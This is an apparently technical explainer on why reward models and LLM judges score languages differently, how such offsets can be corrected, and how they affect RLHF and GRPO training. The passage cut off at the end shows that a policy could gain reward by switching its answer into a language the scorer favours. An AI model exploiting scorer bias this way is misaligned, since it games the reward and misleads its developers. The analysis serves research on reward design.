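A calibrated preference can be used to judge a single answer only when the other answer in the pair is a known standard. If labelers would judge an answer more harmless than a plain refusal 80% of the time, that figure means much the same thing for any prompt. A scorer with a fixed zero builds such a standard into the score.

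## Correcting scores after they are given

A developer who finds an offset between Hindi and English scores often can't retrain the scorer, but can still adjust its scores before using them. These are the main ways to do so, starting with the one that needs the least information:

| Correction | New score | What it needs | What it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a mean | score − (language's average − overall average) | Scores in every language | An offset |
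| z-score | (score − language's average) / language's standard deviation | Enough scores to estimate the spread | An offset and even compression |
| Quantile matching | The English score with the same percentile | Enough scores to estimate the whole distribution | Any distortion that keeps answers in order |
| Double-centring | score − the judge's own departure in that language | Several judges' scores for the same items | Differences between judges |
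| Fitting to human labels | (score − a) / b, with a and b fitted in each language | Human ratings in every language | An offset and even compression |

These corrections don't change how a scorer ranks answers within a language, except that quantile matching may create ties. Pairwise accuracy therefore can't show whether a correction has worked.

### Subtracting a mean

Zhou and colleagues tested the simplest correction on their four reward models. For each model and category of prompt, they calculated

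offset of a language = its average score − the average over all languages,

and subtracted the offset from every score in that language. If Hindi answers average 1 and the overall average is 0, every Hindi score falls by 1. Raising the Hindi cut-off by 1 and leaving the scores alone would have the same effect, so this correction amounts to giving each language its own threshold.

Zhou and colleagues report these acceptance-rate gaps across the 23 languages, with the cut-off at the median:

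| Category | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 points | 13.5 points |
| Chat-Hard | 43.0 points | 13.0 points |
| Reasoning | 20.1 points | 7.5 points |
| Safety | 36.9 points | 12.2 points |
| Average | 33.4 points | 11.6 points |

This is a large improvement for a single subtraction. The study also reports that the correction removed 100% of the variation between the languages' averages. Subtracting each group's average makes the averages equal in any set of numbers, so this result does not confirm that one offset per language captures those differences perfectly, as the study claims it does. The figure of exactly 100% also implies that the offsets came from the same answers used to test them. On new answers, the averages would not match exactly and the gaps would probably be somewhat wider.

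Part of the remaining gap arises because the correction matches averages while the cut-off is a median. Subtracting each language's median instead would have let exactly half of these answers pass in every language. A harder problem is that subtracting a constant from each language's scores cannot equalise pass rates at every cut-off if some languages have a wider spread of scores than others. Scores had a standard deviation of 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian. If both follow bell curves with the same average, a cut-off 8 points above that average accepts 8.8% of English answers and 4.4% of Persian ones. A strict cut-off would then favour English, although the reward models favoured Persian before the correction.

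A constant also can't correct errors that affect particular answers in particular languages. Zhou and colleagues split the variation that remained after the correction into two parts. One is common to all languages, because an answer that scores low in English tends to score low in Greek too. The other, called the language-by-item interaction, is specific to one answer in one language. It averaged 18.8% of the remaining variation, ranging from 10.8% for BTRM-Qwen-2-7B to 25.3% for the Gemma-based Skywork model.

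Some of this interaction would average out over a larger test. With 100 answers per language in each category, some languages will by chance have more answers that are scored too high, and the acceptance-rate gap compares the highest and lowest of 23 languages. If the interaction is random and scores follow bell curves, a rough calculation gives a gap of about 10 points from chance alone. Most of the remaining 11.6 points could therefore disappear with thousands of answers, although individual answers would still be scored too high or too low.

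The corrections in the study also depended on the category of prompt. On the study's common scale, the reward models scored Hindi an average of 0.40 above English in Chat and 1.30 above it in Chat-Hard. A developer who subtracted the average difference, 0.76, from all Hindi scores would leave them 0.36 too low in Chat and 0.54 too high in Chat-Hard. To correct scores more accurately, a system has to identify the category of prompt as well as its language.

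### Matching the spread

A z-score corrects for both an offset and compression. In the earlier straight-line example, answers of quality −5, 0 and 5 score −5, 0 and 5 in English, and −2, 1 and 4 in the other language. Subtracting each language's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22 in both.

The correction works here because the two languages have answers of the same quality. *XQ-MEval* describes a way to ensure this with its translations that have a known number of errors. For each language, the method samples 102 translations at each level from zero to five errors, pools them, and calculates the average and standard deviation of their scores. It then uses these to convert any later score in that language to a z-score.

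The published averages for German and Sinhala show what such a conversion can and can't do. The table gives z-scores calculated from the averages for one to five errors. The full method would give slightly different numbers because it uses individual scores and includes translations without errors.

| Metric | Errors | German, raw | Sinhala, raw | German, z-score | Sinhala, z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
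| COMET | 1 | 87.4 | 92.5 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| COMET | 3 | 75.8 | 85.9 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| COMET | 5 | 64.4 | 79.6 | −1.45 | −1.41 |
| xCOMET | 1 | 91.4 | 69.7 | 1.38 | 1.59 |
| xCOMET | 3 | 74.0 | 37.1 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| xCOMET | 5 | 55.0 | 20.3 | −1.49 | −1.17 |

As translations get worse, COMET's scores fall almost steadily in both languages, so the conversion makes them match almost perfectly. xCOMET's scores for Sinhala level off instead, and a conversion that uses only two numbers per language can't correct that curve. After the conversion, Sinhala translations with one error still score too high compared with German ones, those with three score too low, and those with five score too high.

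To test the method, *XQ-MEval* assembles ten imaginary translation systems of known quality in nine languages, averages each system's scores over the languages, and compares the resulting ranking with the true one. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Normalising the scores raised τ for all seven metrics tested, for example from 0.89 to 0.93 for COMET and from 0.83 to 0.88 for MetricX-23. For individual translations, the gains were similar for COMET (0.42 to 0.48) and xCOMET (0.44 to 0.49), but only 0.01 or 0.02 for metrics that don't use a reference translation.

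The test behind these results favours the method, because the averages and spreads came from the same artificial dataset. In the one small test on real translations, into German and Spanish, correcting scores with the averages and spreads from the artificial data raised one metric's correlation with human rankings from 0.451 to 0.468. That is encouraging, but it is too little evidence to show that the correction works on ordinary text.

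Random error also distorts z-scores, because it widens the spread of scores. If a scorer is noisier in Swahili than in English, dividing by the larger Swahili standard deviation shrinks the real differences between Swahili answers. The corrected scores then have the same spread in both languages, but an equal improvement in quality raises a Swahili score by less than an English one.

### Matching the whole distribution

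Quantile matching replaces a score with the English score at the same percentile. If a Hindi answer scores higher than 80% of Hindi answers, it gets the English score that is higher than 80% of English answers. As a formula,

new score = Q(F(score)),

where F gives the share of Hindi scores at or below a value, and Q gives the English score that has that share of English scores at or below it. This could correct the levelling off in xCOMET's Sinhala scores, because the method doesn't assume that the distortion follows a straight line.

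Quantile matching needs much more data for strict cut-offs. With 100 answers in a language, the cut-off for the top 2% depends on two or three of them. Quantile matching also gives every language the same acceptance rate at every cut-off, even if answers are better in some languages than in others, so a fall to zero in the acceptance-rate gap shows only that the formula worked as designed.

### When the answers are not equally good

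Scores from real traffic are plentiful but unsuitable for estimating these corrections, because a chatbot's real answers are not parallel items. Suppose its English answers deserve an average score of 4 and its Hindi answers an average of 3, and a scorer grades them correctly. Matching the averages raises each Hindi score by 1 relative to English. A mediocre Hindi answer then passes a filter that rejects an equally mediocre English one, and the developer's reports no longer show that the chatbot is weaker in Hindi.

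In the experiment with customer-support conversations in Finno-Ugric languages, a judge gave much lower grammar scores in Estonian than in English. Native speakers also found the Estonian unnatural, so matching the two languages' average scores would have erased a difference that was at least partly real.

Users may also ask different kinds of questions in different languages. In English, the reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested averaged 0.46 in Chat and −2.15 in Safety. If 10% of the prompts in one language and 30% in another are safety prompts, and the rest are chat, the two languages' average scores will differ by 0.52 even if the scorer scores both languages the same way. That is about two-thirds of the average difference between Hindi and English in the same experiment.

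Parallel items avoid both problems only if they cover good answers as well as bad ones. In the straight-line example, an excellent answer scores 5 in English and 4 in the other language. Subtracting the 3-point offset found on bad answers lowers the 4 to 1.

Zhou and colleagues used only rejected answers, both to calculate the offsets they subtracted and to test whether the correction worked. Their reward scores show signs of compression, so the correction may have made good answers in Hindi or Persian score too low. Applying the same offsets to the preferred answers in the dataset would test this.

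### Comparing several judges

Another approach looks for languages in which one judge departs from the others. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, call their version Consensus-Based Calibration. It needs no human labels, but every judge has to score the same items in every language. The procedure has three steps:

1. Average each judge's scores in each language.
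2. Calculate each judge's departure in each language: departure = judge's average in the language − judge's average over all languages − all judges' average in the language + overall average.
3. Subtract the departure from every score that the judge gave in that language.

Statisticians call the second step double-centring, because it removes both the judge's general level and the language's general level. What remains is the part of a score that is peculiar to that judge in that language. Here is the calculation for two imaginary judges:

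| Judge | English average | Hindi average | Departure in English | Departure in Hindi | Corrected English | Corrected Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.6 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| B | 3.2 | 3.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Both | 3.1 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Before the correction, judge A scored Hindi answers 0.6 higher than English ones, and judge B scored them 0.2 higher. Afterwards, both score Hindi answers 0.4 higher. If the Hindi and English answers are equally good, the correction has made the judges equally biased without reducing the average bias. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that correcting a shift common to all judges requires an external anchor.

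Much of the shift in real judges' scores may be common to all of them. The four LLM judges that Zhou and colleagues tested scored Hindi answers 0.26, 0.48, 0.49 and 0.60 higher than English ones. Double-centring would change all four differences to their mean, 0.46.

The method instead aims to rank the judges consistently. In the main experiment, six language models graded the same software projects, written by AI agents, from 0 to 100, across 55 tasks and eight languages. GPT-4o gave the highest average scores in English, Chinese and Turkish, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in the other five languages. GPT-4o's average was 35.6 points above GPT-5.4's in English but 11.3 points below it in Spanish. Mahmood and colleagues call a judge's general level its "skill", but a judge that gives the same work higher scores may simply be more generous.

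They measured consistency as the average Kendall's τ between the rankings of judges in different languages, on tasks that they had not used to estimate the correction:

| Correction | Consistency of the ranking (τ) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.650 |
| Subtracting a mean per language | 0.650 |
| z-score | 0.220 |
| Quantile matching | −0.097 |
| Consensus-Based Calibration | 0.902 |

Subtracting a mean makes no difference because it moves all the judges' scores in a language by the same amount. Quantile matching does poorly because the published code gives every judge the same set of scores, which removes the differences in level that the test's ranking depends on. Z-scores probably fail for a similar reason. Neither result is evidence that these methods would fail to align Hindi and English scores from a single judge.

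Consensus-Based Calibration, by contrast, is designed to pass this test. Once it has removed the departures, each judge's average in a language is the judge's general level plus a constant for that language, so the judges rank in the same order in every language. The value of 0.902 therefore measures how well departures estimated on some tasks carry over to others. They carry over well, but a consistent ranking can still be wrong. If one judge really is better at reading Swahili, the correction removes that difference along with any bias.

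Mahmood and colleagues also compared the scores with human preferences. Five judges graded the preferred and rejected answers to 100 M-RewardBench items in each of seven languages. For each item, the researchers subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's, averaged the difference across the judges, and counted a positive average as agreement with the human label. The correction raised agreement from 68.7% to 76.6%, which they call their strongest evidence that it is useful.

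This gain is hard to explain. In each language, the five judges' departures add up to zero, as A's +0.1 and B's −0.1 do in the table above. Subtracting them changes each judge's lead but not the average of the five, so it can't change the panel's choice. One possible explanation is that the test counted exact ties as disagreements, and tiny rounding errors in the correction turned ties into decisions, about half of them right by luck. Until someone identifies the cause, the 7.9-point gain isn't good evidence for the method.

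The correction is cheap. Collecting the 105,000 scores for the M-RewardBench test cost about $195. Mahmood and colleagues recommend at least three judges and 30 tasks. Even with six judges and 55 tasks, they estimated that a departure could be off by about 10 points out of 100, so only the largest departures, such as GPT-4o's −20.6 in Spanish, clearly exceeded the possible error. Scores in languages outside the original test get no correction.

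### Human ratings as an anchor

Human ratings can settle what the judges' scores can't, because they come from outside the scorer. The simplest way to use them is to fit the line

score = a + b × human rating

separately in each language, and then reverse it:

corrected score = (score − a) / b.

With a = 1 and b = 0.6, as in the straight-line example, Hindi scores of −2 and 4 become −5 and 5, the same as in English. Because the ratings measure the quality of each answer, the Hindi answers don't have to be translations of the English ones or match them in quality. However, dividing by 0.6 also makes random errors in the score two-thirds larger.

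People's ratings can have offsets between languages too. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presents a correction for this. Professional translators rated machine translations between English and 14 other languages on a scale from 1 to 5. A different group rated each language, and some groups were more lenient than others. Because all the raters could read English, they also rated the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences. Each pair consisted of a machine translation and a human one, and earlier raters had already agreed on its score.

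The correction subtracts each group's leniency from its ratings. For example, if the agreed average for the 1,000 pairs is 3.0 and the Hindi raters give them an average of 3.2, they are 0.2 too lenient, and all their ratings fall by 0.2. In the study, translations from Hindi into English had the highest raw average, 4.94. The correction lowered it to 4.64, behind Bosnian and Portuguese, and raised Bulgarian from 3.70 to 4.19. The correlation between the ratings and an automatic translation metric rose from 0.797 to 0.854. Licht and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth to check against, so the higher correlation only suggests that the corrected ratings are more plausible. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), on a large translation project, describes the same use of a common set of English sentences.

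Licht and colleagues also tried adding a second fixed point by assuming that professional human translations are equally good in every language. This let them stretch the scale as well as shift it, but the correlation was slightly lower, at 0.839, and the corrected average for translations from Georgian fell to 0.90, below the bottom of the scale. Adding a second fixed point may make the correction worse if its quality is only assumed.

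This method works on people because different people rate each language. It doesn't transfer directly to a single reward model, which would give the English sentences the same scores every time. But a developer could combine the two corrections by first having Hindi-speaking and Swahili-speaking raters grade a common set of English answers and using those grades to put their ratings on one scale. The developer could then fit the reward model's Hindi and Swahili scores to those ratings.

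Choosing anchors statistically is riskier than having people choose them. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) studies benchmark questions rather than scorers, but the problem is similar because a question may be harder in one language than in another. It used 63 translated school maths problems as anchors, choosing those whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. Even after this adjustment, between 34% and 63% of the other 187 problems, depending on the language, differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. Anchors chosen by ranking can also hide a change in overall difficulty. If every problem became equally harder in Swahili, the ranking would stay the same.

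### Correcting confidence within groups

Multicalibration uses human labels in a more flexible way. A judge that is calibrated overall at 80% confidence may still be right 90% of the time in English and 70% in Hindi. Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within each group as well. Let f be the judge's confidence that people prefer the first of two answers, and let Y be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The average of

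Y − f

should then be close to zero in every group, at every level of confidence.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method that learns such corrections from labelled preferences and a numerical representation of the two answers. It can find groups with systematic errors without being told which groups to check. Across the test datasets, the method reduced calibration error by a median of about 64% for biases linked to the order of the answers, 60% for length, and 46% for answers from the judge's own model family. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. In all 14 combinations of dataset and bias, the method did better than corrections that ignore groups.

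These tests did not include language as a group, although one dataset had prompts in several languages. The guarantees are also weaker for rare groups, which is a concern for languages with few labelled examples. The method corrects only choices between two answers to the same prompt. It could make a judge less overconfident about pairs of Hindi answers, but if both scores in a pair are raised by the same constant, that constant cancels before the correction begins. The method therefore can't fix a single threshold applied to all languages.

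### Which labels are worth buying

If every available judge scores a chatbot's Hindi answers 0.4 higher than its English ones, the judges may all be 0.4 too lenient in Hindi, or the Hindi answers may really be that much better. Both explanations fit the scores equally well, and adding more answers or more judges with the same bias doesn't show which is right. Distinguishing a shift common to all scorers from a true difference in quality requires an anchor. Parallel items can serve as one, but only to the extent that someone has checked that the translations are equally good.

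The most common human labels record which of two answers to the same prompt is better. They are poorly suited to correcting score offsets between languages, because a language's offset shifts both answers' scores equally and cancels out in the comparison. Ratings of single answers are more useful, especially from bilingual people who rate both languages on the same scale.

Bilingual people can also compare a Hindi answer directly with an English one. For a Bradley–Terry reward model, a developer could then fit a constant c in

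P(Hindi answer preferred) = σ(Hindi score − English score − c).

Suppose the Hindi answer scores 1 point higher in every pair, so the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time, but they prefer it only half the time. The fitted c is then 1, and the developer should subtract 1 from the Hindi scores. At best, the developer can estimate c to within about 0.4 from 100 independent comparisons, or about 0.2 from 400, with 95% confidence.

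The answers should also vary widely in quality, because answers of similar quality provide little evidence of compression. Suppose a developer buys 100 ratings in a language, and the reward scores scatter around the straight line with a standard deviation of 5. If half the answers have a quality of −5 and half a quality of 5, the standard error of the slope b is 0.1, small enough to distinguish a slope of 0.6 from one of 1. If the qualities are −1 and 1, the standard error is 0.5, too large to distinguish them. Some ratings should go to answers of intermediate quality, to check whether a straight line fits.

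It is better to pay for labels on real answers from the system that the developer plans to filter than on translated benchmark items, because the real answers include the faults that will occur in use. If money is short, it makes sense to score unlabelled parallel items first, then buy labels for the languages with the largest score shifts. This will miss any language where lenient scoring offsets a real drop in quality, so a small random sample of ratings in every language is still worth buying.

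## Building a scorer whose values have a fixed meaning

A developer training a new scorer can give its scores a fixed meaning during training instead of correcting them afterwards. Training can include information that preferences leave out, such as a label saying whether each answer is harmful, a quality grade or a written rubric. This information fixes the meaning of a score in the language where it was collected, but that meaning may not carry over to other languages.

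### A zero between harmful and harmless

*Safe RLHF* (2023) uses two scorers to train chatbots to be both helpful and harmless. One is an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. The other, the cost model, scores harmfulness, so higher numbers are worse. Its training data record which of two answers is more harmful, and also whether each answer is harmful in itself.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes out the loss. Let c₁ be the cost of the more harmful answer and c₂ the cost of the other, and let s be +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. Then

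loss = −log σ(c₁ − c₂) − log σ(s₁c₁) − log σ(s₂c₂).

Adding a constant to both costs doesn't change the first term, which is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, but it does change the other two. Suppose a harmful answer has a cost of 2 and a harmless one a cost of −1, which gives a loss of 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs keeps the difference at 3 but makes the harmless answer's cost positive, and the loss rises to 2.18. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, whatever the prompt.

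*Safe RLHF* interprets zero as the cost of an imaginary answer on the border between harmful and harmless. This is like scoring each answer against a refusal, as Wang and colleagues did, except that nobody has to write the reference answer.

Zero should mean the same thing in every language with enough labelled answers, assuming labelers in each language use the same threshold. If a cost model added 3 to every Hindi score, its loss on labelled Hindi answers would rise, and training would remove the offset. But if all the labelled answers are in English, a Hindi offset doesn't affect the loss.

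*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset for training such models, keeps this design and uses the same +1 and −1 labels. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that developers often require only that the average cost stay below zero, which lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. Costs of −6 and 4 average −1, although the second answer is harmful. An average over several languages could likewise hide harmful answers in one of them.

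*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that comparing two harmless answers forces the cost model to give one of them a higher cost. That seems a minor problem, since both costs can still be below zero. A more serious objection is that the model heavily penalises terms such as "lock picking" and "dangerous" regardless of context. If the model relies on English keywords, a cost of zero may not separate harmless answers from harmful ones in Hindi.

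*Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead uses a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, without comparisons. The labeling rule treats any answer that could enable harm as unsafe, whatever the user's intention. A score of zero would mean something different under a more permissive rule.

### A probability for each grade

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each answer a probability for every grade from 1 to 9. Its instructions define 1–3 as bad, 4–6 as normal and 7–9 as good. The score is the average grade, weighted by probability, so an answer with a 50% chance of a 7 and a 50% chance of an 8 scores 7.5.

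The basic version learns only from preference pairs. Training maximises the probability that a grade drawn for the preferred answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer. This objective doesn't determine how high the grades are overall, because the probability is 1 whether the model is certain of a 9 and an 8 or of a 2 and a 1. The overall level therefore depends on the instructions and on what the underlying language model already associates with the numbers.

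A second version adds a label of good, normal or bad for each answer. For a good answer preferred to a bad one, the simplest form of the method maximises

P(first answer gets 7–9) × P(second answer gets 1–3).

Grades of 2 and 1 would now fail. The final form counts a wider set of grade combinations, so training keeps pushing good answers toward 9 and bad ones toward 1.

Training with the labels reduced a 32-billion-parameter model's calibration error for the three quality levels to 5.2%, from 10.6% after training on preferences alone. Ranking accuracy on RewardBench fell slightly, from 91.3% to 88.9%, so better calibration doesn't guarantee a better ranking. GPT-4o wrote the first draft of the general training labels and helped verify the test labels, so some of the improvement may be closer agreement with GPT-4o.

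In another test, experts chose 100 very good and 100 very bad answers. The model trained with labels mostly scored the good ones between 7 and 9 and the bad ones between 1 and 3. The test had no mediocre answers, which are the hardest to sort with a cut-off.

One of the paper's experiments concerns a similar problem, although the paper doesn't compare languages. The training data combined 31,000 role-play examples that had quality labels with an equal number of general examples that had only preferences. Adding the general examples raised the model's overall result on role-play from 65.4% to 70.2%. But role-play was the part with quality labels, so the experiment didn't test whether scores keep their meaning in the part without them. A developer with quality labels in English and only preferences in Hindi would need to know that.

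### A judge trained in 72 languages

In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) instead trained LLM judges to apply whatever rubric they receive. The judge, mR3, reads an instruction, a rubric, a prompt and one or two answers, then writes its reasoning, a short explanation and a verdict. The main versions have 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and are built on Qwen3, a family of open models.

To build the training data, Anugraha and colleagues collected over 3 million examples with known verdicts. A larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged them in three ways:

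- with the instructions and reasoning in English
- with the instructions in the language of the example and the reasoning in English
- with both in the language of the example

They kept an example only if all three verdicts were correct, then removed those that a smaller model always got right. The final 100,000 examples cover 72 languages, but about 95% are in just 26 of them, and another 22 languages have only 34 examples in total.

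These are the ranking results for the 14-billion-parameter version and several other judges:

| Judge | M-RewardBench (23 languages) | MM-EVAL (18 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.5% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, before this training | 88.5% | 84.3% |
| R3 14B, a similar judge trained only on English data | 88.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.1% | 85.0% |
| mR3 14B | 89.2% | 86.1% |

mR3 ranks answers slightly better than the much larger model that taught it. The gain over Qwen3-14B is small, although the 4-billion-parameter version improved by 3.1 points on M-RewardBench. Translating the instructions barely changed the larger version's accuracy.

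None of this tests whether a grade means the same thing in two languages. mR3 can in principle grade a single answer, but its published "point-wise" template uses a 1-to-7 scale to compare two answers, where 1 means the first is far better and 7 means the second is far better. The other benchmarks test binary judgments (right or wrong, toxic or not toxic).

The toxicity test comes closest to testing levels, because the judge labels one answer at a time. Results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged answers that are toxic with the share of toxic answers that are flagged. In the two lowest-resource languages, F1 rose from 70.2 for Qwen3-14B to 91.5 for mR3, about the same as in languages with more data. But equal F1 scores don't imply equal strictness. Suppose 100 of 200 answers are toxic. A judge that flags 150 answers, including all the toxic ones, has an F1 of 80, and so does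 a judge that flags only 67 answers, all of them toxic.

In the human study, twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated the judges' reasoning from 1 to 3. When the judges reasoned in the speakers' own languages, mR3 averaged 2.78 for factual accuracy and 2.67 for logic, compared with 2.06 and 2.05 for Qwen3-14B. Telugu showed no improvement on either measure. The speakers also rated the rubrics highly, but nobody asked them whether a given grade represented the same standard in each language.

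### How consistently judges apply the same words

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested consistency by giving five judges the same content in different languages, with up to 20 languages per task and 25 overall. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, school maths, translation, summarising and dialogue. The instructions were always in English.

Their measure was Fleiss' kappa, which researchers normally use to check whether several people agree. Here, each language counts as one rater. The formula is

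kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If a judge accepts half of the answers in each language, its verdicts in two languages would match 50% of the time by chance, and actual agreement of 65% gives a kappa of 0.3.

Fu and Liu give an average kappa of about 0.3. Their detailed results average somewhat lower, at 0.24 for verdicts of correct or incorrect and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. These values sound very poor, but they need careful reading. The judges saw only reference answers, which are meant to be correct, so some of them accepted nearly everything. Chance agreement is then very high, and a few disagreements are enough to make kappa low. The last column here is calculated from the published accuracy and kappa:

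| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions about a passage | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, school maths | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, school maths | 75.9% | 0.26 | 73% |

GPT-3.5 has both the lowest kappa and the highest agreement in this table. But the inconsistency in maths is real, since GPT-4o's verdicts on the same correct solution differed between two languages about a fifth of the time.

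A more detailed rubric did not make the grades more consistent. When Fu and Liu gave GPT-4o specific rules for each grade, kappa fell from 0.32 to 0.22 for questions about a passage and from 0.13 to 0.12 for translation. Asking the judge to explain its grade improved consistency a little in every comparison. Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for multilingual use, was no more consistent than the best general models.

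LLM judges also seem to agree less with people when grading a single answer than when choosing the better of two. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a study in which the average kappa between people and LLM judges was 0.49 for choosing and 0.31 for grading. Agreement was especially low in Bengali and Odia. The two kappas aren't strictly comparable, because a grading scale usually offers more ways to disagree.

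A follow-up, *When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026), used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which should remove the skew. It reports a kappa of only 0.29 for GPT-4.1 on a test about story endings, which is hard to reconcile with the judge's accuracy of 94.6%. Verdicts in two languages can differ only if one of them is wrong, so at that accuracy they must agree at least 89% of the time, and kappa should be about 0.78 or higher. The reported figure would make sense if the calculation compared whether each verdict was right, rather than the verdicts themselves, because nearly every entry would then be "right" and the skew would return.

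These kappas are therefore weak evidence about how consistent current judges are. Liu and colleagues' test of GPT-6.1 is newer and easier to interpret, though it covers only exam questions.

Fu and Lu also propose a way to make judges more consistent. The judge translates an item into several languages, judges each version separately, then judges again using its conflicting verdicts and the reasons for them. On the story test, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 96.9%. But in tests on a small Qwen model, accuracy peaked after three rounds while consistency kept rising, so the judge more often gave consistent but wrong verdicts.

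### Whether scores should be equal at all

The same content doesn't always deserve the same score in every language, though all these methods assume it does. An English answer that tells someone in an emergency to call 911 is good advice in the United States, but a word-for-word Hindi translation is bad advice for most readers because the number in India is 112. A scorer would be wrong to give the translation the same score. Forms of address, legal advice and jokes raise similar problems. CARB's tests of cultural content also rely on the idea that the right score can differ between languages.

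Toxicity also depends partly on local knowledge. In one example from Anugraha and colleagues, mR3 judged a Chinese story about a feud between two friends, and it flagged a possible ethnic bias when reasoning in Chinese but not in English. But some differences between reasoning languages come from mistakes rather than norms. When mR3 reasoned in English about a Korean text, it wrongly guessed that a vulgar insult meant "two years", and no Korean norm would justify a score based on that misreading.

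The objection is a good reason to allow different scores for answers that depend on culture, but not for arithmetic or code, where a correct solution is correct in any language. Yet mR3's accuracy on maths was 95.2% in seven high-resource languages and 89.0% in the two lowest-resource ones. The reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested also had an acceptance-rate gap in Reasoning, which consists of maths and code. Cultural differences also don't explain why those models scored English lowest, because any answers that suited American readers better should have lost points in translation.

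A developer could require equal scores across languages for maths and code, and ask local speakers to rate answers that depend on culture. The maths results can't replace those ratings, because the score offset between two languages can be much larger on difficult chat questions than on maths.

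## Training one model on several languages with one reward

A developer who trains a chatbot in several languages can often use a reward model that gives higher scores in Hindi than in English. Most training methods compare answers to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to all their scores makes no difference. The gap can cause problems when the answers being compared are in different languages, or when the developer compares scores across prompts to choose what the model learns from.

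### Training with a penalty for change

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. To stop the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a copy of the model from before this training. They then look for the model with the highest value of

average score − β × KL.

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution. The best possible model gives answer a to prompt x the probability

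(reference model's probability of a) × e^(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to x add up to 1.

If a reward model adds 3 to every score for a Hindi prompt, the top of this fraction grows by a factor of e^(3/β) for every answer. Z(x) grows by the same factor, so no probability changes. Such constants therefore don't affect the best model, as *Direct Preference Optimization* proves.

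Compression doesn't cancel, so if one language's scores are compressed, the same reward and the same β change the model less in that language. If the scores are only 0.6 times as far apart, the exponent becomes 0.6 × r/β, which is the same as replacing β with β/0.6. With β at 0.1, the model trains in that language as if β were 0.17. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, and one scores 0.2 points higher in English. After training, the higher-scoring answer is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the other, a split of 88% to 12%. In the compressed language, its lead is only 0.12 points, so it is 3.3 times as probable, a split of 77% to 23%.

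These figures describe the theoretically optimal model. Real training stops before reaching that optimum. All languages also share the network's weights, so some of what the model learns from English prompts will probably carry over to other languages.

### Scoring answers in groups

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt and training compares them with each other. An answer with a positive "advantage" becomes more probable, and one with a negative advantage becomes less so. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, give the formula:

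advantage = (score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation.

GRPO cancels an offset or compression in a language's reward scores as long as every answer in the group is in that language. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 3 have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Adding 3 to each score gives 4, 5 and 6, which have the same advantages. So do the compressed scores 1.6, 2.2 and 2.8.

Dividing scores by their spread can't repair a noisy ranking, though. If the random error is as large in the language with compressed scores as in English, dividing by the smaller spread magnifies the error along with the real differences. Training then takes steps of the usual size, but more of them go in the wrong direction.

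The cancellation also depends on what counts as a group. Suppose a developer pools three English answers, scoring 1, 2 and 3, with three equally good Hindi answers, scoring 4, 5 and 6, and normalises all six together:

| | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| English advantage | −1.46 | −0.88 | −0.29 |
| Hindi advantage | 0.29 | 0.88 | 1.46 |

Training now makes the worst Hindi answer more probable and the best English answer less probable. These errors largely average out with enough samples, because a model can't make every possible answer to a prompt more probable at once, but they add a lot of noise when there are only a few answers per prompt. Pooling also doesn't correct compression, since all languages share one standard deviation.

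### An incentive to change language

A model can answer an English question in Hindi, so a group of answers to the same prompt can contain two languages. Suppose a group has four answers to an English prompt, all in English at first. The model then writes one of the two middling answers in another language, and the scorer gives it 3 more points.

| Answer | Quality | Advantage, all in English | Score after the switch | Advantage after the switch |
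|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | −1.41 | 1 | −1.18 |
| Middling | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.51 |
| Best | 3 | 1.41 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Middling, switches language | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1.52 |

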